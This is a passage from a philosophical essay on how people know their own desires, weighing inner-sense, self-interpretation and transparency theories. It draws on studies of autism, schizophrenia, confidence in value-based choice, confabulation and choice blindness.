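There is good evidence that autistic people have difficulty reading other people's minds. In one study, children saw two comic strips, one of a boy jumping into a pool and one of a boy falling in, and had to say which boy meant to get wet. Autistic children did considerably worse than children with intellectual disabilities. As evidence about self-knowledge, Nichols and Stich rely largely on a 1994 study by Russell Hurlburt, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith. Three adults with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis for autistic people with near-normal IQs, carried a beeper and noted what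 was in their minds whenever it sounded. Robert reported picturing his hand turning a key in a lock while he tried to work out why the newly made key didn't work. Nelson reported an image of an old woman he had seen struggling to cross the road, and sympathy for her. Peter reported no inner experience in response to the beeps, but could talk about his current experience in interviews.

The sample was only three people, and all of them could pass simple tests of theory of mind, so none lacked the ability altogether. Peter, who reported least, was also the least advanced in understanding mental states, as we would expect if the same faculty reads our own minds and other people's. Robert and Nelson mostly reported images and feelings. Carruthers holds that the mindreading faculty has access to both, so on his view their reports don't require a separate mechanism.

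Some of the evidence on autism does concern desire. Helen Tager-Flusberg found that autistic children often talked about desires and perceptions, more than children with Down syndrome of the same mental age did, but rarely mentioned believing or thinking. However, a child who says "want juice" may be asking for juice rather than describing her own mind. Nichols and Stich also cite the memoirs of the autistic writer Temple Grandin. She recalls reasoning, before she could speak, that the only way to tell her mother she didn't want to wear a hat was to scream and throw it on the floor. If her memory is accurate, she knew what she wanted at an age when she could not reliably attribute beliefs to other people. But she wrote this as an adult, and she could have thrown the hat because she disliked it, without having any belief about her dislike.

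Some patients with schizophrenia have passivity experiences, in which their own feelings, wishes or actions seem to be under outside control. One described watching their fingers pick up a pen and feeling like a puppet on cosmic strings. The psychologist Christopher Frith first attributed these experiences to a failure to monitor one's own intentions, and later to a deficit in theory of mind. But he and Rhiannon Corcoran found that patients with passivity experiences answered theory-of-mind questions quite well. Nichols and Stich infer that the fault lies in the monitoring mechanism. They also cite a study by Hurlburt in which four patients with schizophrenia were asked to report their inner experience whenever a beeper sounded. One, who had symptoms throughout, could not do the task, and another could do it only until symptoms appeared.

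These findings mostly concern actions, intentions and passing thoughts. They don't show that the patients can't tell what they want. Someone who complains of having an alien wish has noticed the wish and is wrong only about whose it is.

Carruthers disputes both halves of the dissociation. In 1996 he cited the beeper study of autistic adults as a sign that autistic people may have severe difficulty accessing their own thoughts and emotions. He also lists research on autism and schizophrenia as evidence for his theory. The theory allows an alternative explanation of passivity experiences, in which the mindreading faculty works normally but receives abnormal input. If Anna's hand moved without the usual sense that she was moving it, she might well conclude that someone else was responsible, even with her mindreading faculty intact. She could then pass every test about other people's minds and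 still misinterpret her own actions.

Nichols and Stich describe only one disorder in terms of undetected desires. In anarchic hand, one hand makes complex, goal-directed movements that the patient doesn't intend and can't stop. A 63-year-old woman said that at dinner her left hand had taken fish bones from the leftovers and, to her dismay, put them in her mouth. Nichols and Stich suggest that the movements came from a desire to taste the bones, which a faulty monitoring mechanism had failed to detect.

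It isn't clear that she had this desire. Carruthers explains that affective states prompt movements automatically, by a route separate from the one that produces pleasure or displeasure. Food on a plate might therefore have triggered the movement even though nothing about eating the bones appealed to her. Nichols and Stich treat the disorder only as an intriguing possibility, because theory-of-mind researchers had not studied such patients.

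### Value and confidence in the brain

Brain imaging provides some evidence about desire in healthy adults. De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (*Confidence in value-based choice*, 2012) used functional magnetic resonance imaging to study people making choices. Participants chose between two snacks and then rated their confidence in the choice (Fleming and De Martino, *Metacognition and Confidence in Value-Based Choice*). A choice in such a task is accurate if the person picks the snack they value more, so researchers need a separate measure of value, such as how much the person would pay for each snack.

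Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, reflected both the comparison between the snacks' values and the participants' confidence. Participants differed in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. De Martino and colleagues could predict this introspective ability from how closely activity in the ventromedial region was coupled with activity in the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies further forward and to the side. They conclude that the link between the two regions enables us "both to want and to express knowledge of what we want". According to *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, their hypothesis is that the rostrolateral region picks up confidence signals in the ventromedial region and makes them available for self-report.

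One region represents the value of the snacks, and another uses that result to represent confidence in the choice, which looks a little like a monitoring mechanism. But a participant who picks the crisps and says she is fairly sure is judging how good her choice was, not reporting how much she wants crisps.

A later study from the same laboratory, *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning*, came closer to measuring reports of desire by asking people how confident they were in their estimates of an item's value. The ventromedial region was again involved, but the researchers found no confidence signal in the rostrolateral region. They tentatively suggest that the two regions have different roles in reading out uncertainty. If so, the rostrolateral region may help people assess a choice they have just made without helping them know what they want.

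Value and confidence are also difficult to separate within the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. People tend to be more confident when one option is much better than the other, and when the option they chose has a high value. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* therefore considers whether activity that researchers have attributed to confidence instead represents the values from which people derive it. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* reports interference between the two kinds of signal.

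The region's confidence signals don't seem to be specific to desire either, since *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain* cites studies that found them across a range of tasks and cognitive domains. All these imaging results are also correlational. To learn whether reading a value can fail on its own, researchers would have to find people who still choose the snacks they value but can no longer tell when they have chosen well.

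### Do people use both methods?

Carruthers calls Nichols, Stich and Goldman "dual method" theorists because they think people sometimes detect their own mental states and sometimes apply mindreading to themselves. He thinks the three had to adopt this position because of evidence of confabulation, in which people sincerely report thoughts they almost certainly never had.

Carruthers objects that those who think people use both direct access and interpretation have no principled account of when people use which method. Many confabulations concern ordinary thoughts that people should have been paying attention to. For example, people who believe they have freely written an essay against their own opinion often report a changed opinion afterwards. Carruthers argues that a direct question about the topic ought to bring the original opinion to mind. If people then had direct access to it, they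 would know their answer was false, which should make them feel worse, but they feel better. He concludes that interpretation is the only method people have.

Nichols and Stich do have an answer in one case. Young children who find pencils in a candy box often say they thought all along that it contained pencils. Nichols and Stich suggest that the monitoring mechanism left a correct but weak memory of the earlier belief, and that a mistaken inference from the child's theory of mind overrode it. If so, strengthening the memory should help children report the earlier belief correctly.

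Tim German and Alan Leslie ran an experiment that fits this prediction. Each child hid a biscuit, went behind a screen while someone moved the biscuit, and then searched in the wrong place. Some of the children watched a video of their own search, while others watched a different child in the same situation. Those who saw themselves were much more likely to say they had held a false belief. This is difficult to explain if children rely only on a theory of mind that is equally deficient when applied to themselves and to others. But Carruthers's theory could also explain the result, since the video may have reminded children how they had pictured the biscuit in its hiding place. The experiment also tested children's understanding of belief rather than desire.

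The objection shows that the dual-method view is incomplete, though not that it is false. Without knowing when each method operates, we can't predict which of Anna's answers to trust. Carruthers's account of pleasure suggests one way to tell when each method applies to desires. People might have something close to direct access when they are consciously attracted to an option, and might have to interpret themselves when they report goals or long-standing desires they don't feel at the time. Anna's answer could then depend on both methods, if she noticed that the city attracted her and inferred from her flat-hunting that she had already made it her goal to move there.

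### Failing separately

The argument from autism and schizophrenia compares reading one's own mind with reading other people's. This comparison matters for choosing between Carruthers's account and Nichols and Stich's, but either account could pass the dissociation test for a separate component. If Carruthers is right and Anna's mindreading faculty stopped working, she could still want the job and pursue it, but she couldn't say that she wanted it or say what her friend wanted.

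To support the monitoring mechanism, researchers would need a patient who chooses consistently, plans well, understands other people and has normal imagery and feelings, but can find out what she wants only by observing herself. No patient described so far fits this profile. None of these studies tests whether people can still report their desires accurately after losing the ability to plan, either.

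People with alexithymia come closer in some respects, since they have emotions and act on them but have marked difficulty identifying and describing them. The condition is common among autistic people, which makes it harder to treat autism as a case of intact self-reading. But not all autistic people have alexithymia, and many people with alexithymia are not autistic, so the two conditions may have different causes.

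Alexithymia also mainly concerns emotions. Someone with it may know that she wants to leave a party but be unable to say whether she is anxious or bored. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires that ask people how well they understand their feelings, so the measure relies on self-knowledge. A more direct test would compare what people with alexithymia say they want with what they repeatedly choose. If people learn their desires partly from feelings of attraction, the reports of people with alexithymia should match their choices less well than other people's do. If an undamaged mechanism simply copies desires, there is no reason to expect this difference.

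## Can we learn what we want by looking at the world?

If Anna uses the transparency method, she answers her friend's question about her own mind by answering a question about the job. She doesn't examine her feelings, inner speech or behaviour.

The idea comes from a remark the philosopher Gareth Evans made about belief in 1982. He observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Evans wrote that you must answer in this way. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020) point out in *Eyes Directed Outward* that this is too strong, since you could truthfully reply that you have never thought about it. The claim that has interested other philosophers is the weaker one, that people can find out what they believe by looking at the world.

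### From belief to desire

In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne turns Evans's remark into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. The rule can hardly go wrong, because you have to believe p before you can apply it. Even if Anna wrongly thinks that it is raining, she will be right that she believes it. A similar rule would be a hopeless way to learn what other people believe. Anna can't conclude from the coin in her pocket that her friend believes it is there.

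Nichols and Stich thought that nothing similar could work for desire, because they saw no plausible way to turn "What do you want to do?" into a question about the world. Byrne replies with an example in which a companion asks whether he wants to eat at a sushi bar across town or an Indian restaurant across the street. He considers the food, the décor and the journey, concludes that the Indian restaurant is the better choice, and says that he wants to go there. He reaches this answer without considering any facts about his present desires.

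This suggests the rule that if something is the best option, you should believe that you want to do it. But Byrne might also know that he wants sushi, his second choice. Or he might dislike both cuisines and his companion, and go to dinner only because the companion would otherwise refuse to publish his poetry. Dinner is then the best option, but he knows he doesn't want it. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable". His rule, where φ stands for any action, is "If φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ."

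Suppose Anna follows the rule. She considers that the job pays well and the work is interesting, but that she would be far from her father. She still judges that taking the job is desirable, and concludes that she wants it. She doesn't treat the flats she has looked at as evidence. Her friend couldn't learn what Anna wants by the same method, because the friend's view of what is desirable may not match Anna's desires.

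The rule is less reliable than the one for belief, since people sometimes judge an option desirable but don't want it. Byrne claims only that people's desires tend to match their judgements of desirability, whether or not those judgements are correct. The rule also covers only wanting in the everyday sense. Some philosophers would say that Byrne must want to go to the dinner, because he goes intentionally. He answers that an ordinary person in his position would deny wanting to go. So if Anna has adopted the job as a goal because every alternative is worse, following the rule won't lead her to conclude that she wants it, even though she is disposed to take it.

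### What "desirable" has to mean

Byrne uses "desirable" in a dictionary sense, in which a desirable thing has qualities that cause people to desire it, such as being pleasant or excellent. These are qualities of the job, so Anna can look for them without first knowing what she wants. If "desirable" meant "desired by me", the rule would be that Anna should believe she wants the job if she wants it.

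A critic could reply that Anna's desires are among the things that make the job desirable. Byrne thinks people rarely reason this way. When he wonders whether to join a discussion in his department's lounge, he asks whether the others would applaud his remarks or he would embarrass himself. He doesn't ask whether he wants to join in. His desire may explain why he joins, but that doesn't mean he counted it as a reason to join.

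The critic might then say that a desirable option is one a person would want under ideal conditions, free of depression, drunkenness and ignorance. Byrne replies that even if this is right, people normally reason in the other direction. Someone first knows that a bike ride would be enjoyable and then infers that they would want it if they weren't depressed.

People sometimes draw on other mental states when they judge whether something is desirable. Roche imagines deciding whether it would be desirable to learn the tuba, and counting a preference for string instruments against it. Roche argues that the resulting judgement is still about learning the tuba, just as the judgement that a bridge is unsafe is about the bridge even if one's own fear prompted it. Roche adds that people might know the preference by the same method. In that case, some judgements of desirability must be possible without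 further self-knowledge, or the explanation would never end. Byrne's remarks about food suggest that it could end with judgements about flavour. Someone who tries a dish for the first time can tell whether they like it by attending to its flavour, and even a rat, which presumably has little self-knowledge, can detect good and bad tastes.

Conlan, Merlo and Wright raise a different difficulty. Byrne admits that people can easily miss the relevant sense of "desirable", whereas nobody has trouble understanding "Do I want this?" Why would people answer an easy question by first answering one they can easily misunderstand? Roche's view that people use the method without noticing offers a partial answer, because someone can follow a rule without being able to define its terms. But if people don't notice that they use the method, we can't simply ask them whether they do.

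### Does the method need a special mechanism?

Byrne calls a theory of self-knowledge economical if it relies only on abilities that people also need for knowing about other things. He calls inner-sense theories extravagant because they add an internal scanner. Anna can already think about salaries and cities and draw conclusions. She also has the concept of wanting, which she needs to understand her friend's question. If the transparency method works, these abilities are enough for her to learn what she wants.

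Byrne also argues that people know all their mental states by fundamentally the same capacity. If they knew their beliefs by the transparency method and their sensations by a scanner, someone with a broken scanner could say what she believed but would have to infer that her shin itched from noticing that she was scratching it. Byrne says that such cases never seem to occur. He concludes that the capacity to know one's beliefs is enough to know one's other mental states, and since that capacity is only ordinary reasoning, ordinary reasoning should also reveal desires.

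This second argument is weak. Alexithymia looks like a partial counterexample, since people who have it can presumably still say what they believe. Also, if a single mechanism monitored every kind of mental state, damage to it would affect access to all of them, which would explain why people don't lose access to their sensations alone. The appeal to economy is better, but it favours the transparency method only if both theories fit the evidence equally well. The saving is also modest, because the device Nichols and Stich propose is so simple.

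Some critics doubt that Byrne's theory is economical. Conlan, Merlo and Wright argue that "it is raining" is terrible evidence for "I believe that it is raining", so nobody could rationally infer one from the other. Byrne could say that people move from one thought to the other without inference, but then something else would have to produce the transition, probably a special mechanism. They don't extend this objection to the rule for desire, where they accept that the inference is more reasonable. Baker argues in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy* that Byrne's accounts of perception and intention (which also matters for desire) rest on further commitments that make the theory uneconomical.

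### Desirable but not wanted

Byrne describes lying miserably on the sofa while the sun shines outside. He knows that a bike ride by the river is a desirable option and that it would cheer him up. But he doesn't want to go, and he knows that he doesn't. If he always followed his rule, he would wrongly conclude that he wanted to go.

Byrne therefore adds an exception. People don't apply the rule to an option if they believe they intend to do something else, they can't do both, and the other thing is neither desirable nor better overall. Byrne intends to stay on the sofa and sees almost nothing to be said for it. He reasons that nothing would stop him from going cycling if he wanted to. The last condition allows for cases like the restaurants, where he can intend to eat Indian food and still know that he would also like sushi.

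Ashwell (2012), in *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, objects that this exception covers too few cases. The sofa may be comfortable, which makes staying there desirable too, and the person may still know they don't want to exercise. Ashwell also describes someone who thinks having children in a loving home would be valuable, but who also sees good reasons not to have any. They intend to remain childless and find that they have no desire for children. Similarly, Anna could think that the job is excellent and that staying at home would be good, and still know that the job doesn't tempt her.

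Ashwell also argues that the exception relies on the knowledge it is meant to explain. If staying on the sofa has nothing to recommend it, the only reason someone could give for intending to stay is that they don't want to exercise. They would then have to know what they want before they knew what they intended. This objection is less convincing than the first, because someone could stay put out of inertia and only then realise they had no intention of getting up.

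Byrne still has to explain how people know their intentions. According to Conlan, Merlo and Wright, his rule is roughly that if you will do something, you should believe that you intend to do it, unless your belief that you will do it is based on good evidence. The exception covers cases such as dying, which you know you will do but don't intend. To apply the exception, you have to know what your belief is based on, and they object that Byrne never explains how people know this.

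Ashwell suggests that people who want to keep the transparency method should replace judgements of value with appearances of value. Anna may believe her dentist that flossing is desirable even though it doesn't appeal to her. Another glass of wine may look attractive to her even when she judges it a bad idea, much as two lines can look unequal after she has measured them and found them equal. On this account she wants the wine and doesn't want to floss, which seems right. But Ashwell concedes that the account probably isn't economical, since it needs a faculty that makes things look valuable and a causal connection from desires to these appearances. The account is also close to Peterson's appeal to feelings of attraction.

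### Roche's repairs

Roche keeps judgements of desirability but changes what they are about. Byrne discusses only desires to do things, while Roche includes desires for states of affairs, so Anna can also use the method to learn that she wants her father to recover. Roche also requires the judgement to take everything into account. Learning the tuba might be desirable because one loves music and knows a great teacher, but undesirable because one lacks the time and has a bad back. The method uses the overall verdict, which people can usually reach quickly.

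This gives Roche an answer to the case of the comfortable sofa. The person may think that exercise is desirable in some respects but not overall, perhaps partly because they feel apathetic. If they do think it desirable overall, Roche says, they may have other evidence that they don't want it, such as not having moved. They can then set the transparency method aside and interpret themselves as they would anyone else.

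Roche gives a similar account of desires that people consider bad. In one example, Sinclair has decided that he urgently needs to give up smoking, and judges that having a cigarette at his break would be undesirable. But he keeps checking his watch, peers at the bag where a colleague keeps her cigarettes, and silently tells himself that he needs one. Roche suggests that Sinclair may have only an urge, which is always conscious and, unlike a desire, doesn't respond to reasons. Or he may want a cigarette and infer this from his anxiety, imagery and inner speech. Roche says the same about the philosopher Gary Watson's example of a mother who briefly wants to drown her screaming baby.

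The first suggestion mostly changes what the state is called. If the state disposes Sinclair to smoke, someone who wants to know what he desires can't ignore it. The second is plausible, but it adopts Carruthers's account for these cases and leaves open when people use each method. Roche answers that self-interpretation can take over when people have evidence about their desires. But people nearly always have some evidence. Anna's, for example, includes the flats she looked at.

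How well the method works depends on how often people's desires agree with their judgements of what is desirable. Roche admits to having no definitive argument that they agree often enough, but gives everyday examples, such as parents who want their children to be healthy and think this is desirable. The two could agree because they have a common cause, as when Roche's interest in personal identity makes the television series *Severance* seem worth watching and also makes Roche want to watch it. The judgements don't have to be good ones for the method to work. Someone who sees nothing desirable in ending sexism in hiring probably doesn't want it to end. These examples make frequent agreement plausible, but they are not a representative sample. To measure how often the two agree, researchers would need evidence of people's desires other than their own reports.

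Some cases remain difficult even with Roche's changes. Someone might judge that an option is desirable overall, have no other evidence about their desires, and still know that they don't want it. Conflicting desires are another problem. If Anna takes her father's illness into account, she may judge that the job is undesirable overall and conclude that she doesn't want it, when in fact she does want it and is torn for that reason. She could avoid this mistake by considering living abroad and being near her father separately and finding each desirable, but then her answer depends on how she divides up the question.

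The method also doesn't show how strong a desire is. Byrne deals with wanting and leaves preference aside. He could add that people want something more strongly the more desirable they judge it to be. But Ashwell describes really wanting to stay in bed all morning and getting up anyway, because the reasons for staying are weak. Someone who judged the strength of their desires by the strength of their reasons would report a weak desire in this case.

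The method fails the specificity test even when it gives the right answer, because Anna's yes comes directly from how good the job looks to her. If a recruiter convinced her that the job was excellent without changing her desire, she would start saying that she wanted it.

### Making up one's mind

Byrne mentions that in his restaurant example he forms a new desire, since he had no wish to eat at the Indian restaurant before his companion asked. Moran makes such cases central to his account of self-knowledge. He points out that "I don't know what I want" can mean that a person has a desire they haven't identified. They then face what Moran calls a theoretical question, which they answer by discovering something about themselves. It can also mean that they haven't made up their mind, and then they face a deliberative question, which they answer by deciding. If Anna asks herself the deliberative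 question, she thinks about whether the job is worth wanting, and may come to want it as a result.

Moran's claim is about desires that depend on reasons, unlike hunger or fatigue, and he doesn't think that people can choose their desires at will. Someone who wants to change jobs will normally lose that desire on learning that the new job involves more heavy lifting and a more toxic workplace. Moran thinks we can expect this responsiveness from a rational person, although it sometimes fails. When it does, the person may still learn of the desire from evidence, but will be estranged from it, like the patient who takes her therapist's word that she wants revenge.

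Ashwell objects that people can know a desire without endorsing it. Someone who wants to watch another episode of a crime drama when they should be working doesn't learn this by judging that the episode is worth watching. The desire still seems to be their own, since they feel guilty about it. Ashwell asks why, if a simple causal connection lets them know this desire, it couldn't do the same for all the others. Ashwell concludes that deliberation is sometimes a way to form a desire and sometimes a response to one they have already noticed, but isn't generally how people find out what they want. Cortés Bau's master's thesis also limits the transparency method to some desires, by distinguishing active from passive self-knowledge.

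Moran's view matters to the non-interference test even if it isn't true of every desire. If Anna has wanted the job for months, her friend's question may remind her that she does. If she hasn't made up her mind, the question may start the deliberation that produces the desire. Her yes is true in both cases, but in the second it isn't a passive reading, because she formed the desire while deciding how to answer. Her friend can't tell from the answer which case it is. Signs that she wanted the job before the question would help, but their absence would prove little, since a desire can be inactive for a long time.

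Moran's view doesn't rule out a monitoring mechanism. Anna could form the desire by deliberating, and the mechanism could then copy it. The mechanism would still pass the test, but asking Anna what she wants would have affected what she wants. Her answer would be good evidence of what she wants now that she has thought about it, but much weaker evidence of what she wanted before.

### Could a desire be a judgement of value?

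If wanting the job were just judging it to be good, Anna could know her desires almost as securely as her beliefs. In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Ashwell argues that desires can't be judgements of value if people know their desires directly and with special authority. People often judge that exercise is valuable but report that they don't want to exercise. If desires were judgements of value, these reports would be false, and people would be systematically wrong about what they want.

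A defender of the view could say that such people do want to exercise and only lack the motivation. Ashwell replies that they would then be judging their desires by their motivation, which on this view is something separate. They would not know their desires directly, and they would often get them wrong. The argument also counts against identifying desires with appearances of value. Someone who wants another glass of wine may see it as attractive, but they also feel drawn to reach for the bottle, and they use this feeling to judge what they want. Ashwell concludes that if introspection of desire is direct and privileged, motivation must be at least part of desire.

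Ashwell suspects the premise is false, at least as a general account of how people know their desires. People make mistakes about their desires, like the heroine of a romantic comedy who discovers she has wanted to be with someone all along. So if Anna says "It's a wonderful job, but I don't want it", we can either accept her report and give up the idea that desires are judgements of value, or keep that idea and say she is wrong about what she wants.

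*Judgment Internalism* concludes instead that evaluative judgements are necessarily connected to motivation. It starts from the claim that the transparency method gives people knowledge of their desires, and argues that such a connection best explains this. Ashwell's examples cast doubt on whether the method does give people this knowledge. Even if it is usually reliable, the common causes that Roche describes could explain its reliability without a necessary connection.

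## How accurate are people about what they want and why they choose?

It is partly an empirical question whether people's judgements of desirability match their desires often enough for the transparency method to work. The same is true of the reliability of any other method. Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared what people say about their choices with the choices themselves.

The results bear on accuracy, privileged access and separateness, which are easy to confuse. Suppose Anna says salary matters most to her when she compares jobs, and it does influence her choices most. Her report is accurate, but it isn't evidence of privileged access if a friend who has watched her choose could guess just as well. She could also have privileged access without a separate component for knowing what she wants, because she can hear her own inner speech and her friend can't.

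In most of the experiments, researchers ask people why they chose something, which is a different question from what they want. Nichols and Stich would expect more mistakes about reasons than about current desires.

### Reasons that people make up

The classic case for inaccuracy is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. In another study, 378 shoppers comparing four different nightgowns also favoured the right-hand end. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

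In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. On average, learning the pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

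People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them. If so, an observer who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who had not seen the file guessed what the effects would be.

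For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relation.) For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, the readers' correlations were only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about equally badly. Accuracy isn't enough to establish privileged access, since the observers had nothing to introspect and still matched the readers' accuracy about intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore suggest that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

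These results don't measure how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose the situations largely because they expected people to make mistakes. They also concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their data don't hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects. Other critics objected to the statistical tests and found evidence in the job-applicant data that readers did have some access to what had influenced them.

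A different objection is that the stocking study tests the wrong kind of self-knowledge. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), sceptics treat the causes of a decision process as the target of introspection, when the target should be the process itself. Nisbett and Wilson guess that shoppers may have held off choosing while they looked at the garments on the left. A shopper who did this could know that she had compared the pairs and thought the last one best, without knowing that the order had affected her judgement. A commentator on Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) calls the set-up "a virtual invitation to confabulation". Since the stockings were identical, any reason a shopper gave for one pair being better had to be wrong.

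I'm persuaded that this last point limits how far the result extends. But it doesn't justify the shoppers' explanations, since they could have said that they saw no difference. Their mistakes were also about why they preferred a pair, so they may still have known which pair they preferred.

### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment can show only that position influenced the group, and some people may have chosen the right-hand pair for other reasons. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individual mistakes. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used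 a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even counting people who later said they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces were less alike. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for real choices and for swapped ones.

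Some of the reasons can't have been true, because people praised features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original choice. One participant said she had chosen a woman for her smile, though the woman in the picture she was now holding looked solemn. These participants had evidently retained some information about their original choice. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

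Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switch but didn't like to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* cites later work in which many people still missed the changes when researchers took attention, engagement and social pressure into account. The effect occurs with food and drink as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

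It's less clear what these mistakes show about desire. Participants may have reported their preference correctly when they pointed to a face. Their mistake came later, when they had to remember which face they had chosen and explain why. Someone who slightly preferred one of two strangers' faces has little reason to remember which one, even a few seconds later. Anna would surely notice if her friend congratulated her on deciding to stay at home, but she might accept a wrong account of which of two similar flats she had liked better.

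Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure the internal evidence that people ignore in such cases. Thirty participants looked at an overlaid face and spiral and freely chose which to attend to. The researchers inferred each choice from electrical activity at the scalp, then showed an image as feedback. On a quarter of the trials, they deliberately showed the wrong image. Participants' reports depended on both the brain signals and the feedback. They were more confident when they accepted wrong feedback than when they correctly contradicted it, especially if the brain signals had been weak and variable.

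The researchers conclude that introspection combines internal evidence with outside cues, which would explain why choice blindness is common but not universal. However, their method for identifying the choice was right only about 78% of the time when they checked it against known targets. When it was wrong, the feedback they intended to be false was actually true, and a participant who confidently agreed with it was right. Such errors are most likely when the signals are weak, so they could account for some of the pattern. The experiment also concerned attention, and participants had no particular reason to want the face or the spiral.

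### Split brains and rewarded children

Some striking confabulations come from people whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one such patient, P.S. They showed a chicken claw only to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene only to his right. Asked to pick matching pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

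P.S. sincerely gave a reason that had nothing to do with the snow. This fits Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves, since P.S. seems to have explained the shovel as an onlooker might. But the operation had cut off the parts of his brain that produced speech from the information that explained his left hand's choice, and a monitoring mechanism would also fail if surgery disconnected it from the states it reads. His case shows that people can produce fluent reasons without access to the real ones, but it doesn't show how often people with intact brains do so.

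Psychologists have also cited the overjustification effect, in which a reward for doing something makes people less keen to do it without one. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Nisbett studied nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. The experimenters promised some of the children a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received a surprise certificate or none.

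One possible explanation is that the children concluded from the promised certificate that they had been drawing for the reward, and so didn't much like drawing. If so, they inferred what they wanted from their own behaviour, and the inference weakened the desire. This kind of self-interpretation would fail the non-interference test. But the experimenters measured how long the children drew, not what they believed about themselves. The promise might have made drawing feel like a chore without any such inference, in which case a child who said she no longer wanted to draw would have been right.

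### Comparing reports with a hundred choices

To check people's accounts of their choices, researchers need to know how they actually choose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied this in people choosing homes and films. Their five studies had 1,144 participants in all, from samples that matched the US population in age, race and gender. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot, dialogue and cinematography for films. The homes were hypothetical, but participants in the film study had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen.

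The researchers then looked for the formula that best fitted each person's choices. On the standard model, the value of home A is

V(A) = w<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>9</sub>a<sub>9</sub>,

where a<sub>1</sub> might be A's size, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w<sub>1</sub> the weight the person gives to size, from −1 to 1. A negative weight means that the person prefers less of something, such as traffic. The person tends to choose the home with the higher total. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of three shortcuts, which people can combine. Someone might choose by a single attribute, or give equal weight to every attribute they consider, or notice only which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the standard model, but only 40% of these participants did. Some of the apparent inaccuracy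 in the older work may therefore have come from fitting the wrong model.

After the choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut. For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlations were high:

| | Homes (same choices for everyone) | Homes (different choices for each person) | Films |
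|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Excluding people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Only each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

Around half of the participants in the studies of homes used only one attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. Someone who always chose the larger home could score a perfect 1 just by saying so. Such participants raised the averages, but the averages remained high without them. The results were also similar when the researchers dropped attributes with a reported weight near zero, so participants didn't score well merely by knowing which attributes they had ignored.

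People were less accurate about their method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported their use of all three shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Neither questionnaires about self-reflection and insight nor tests of attention and reasoning predicted who would be accurate. If people's opinion of their own insight doesn't predict their accuracy, the questionnaires researchers use to measure alexithymia may also be a poor guide to who can report their desires.

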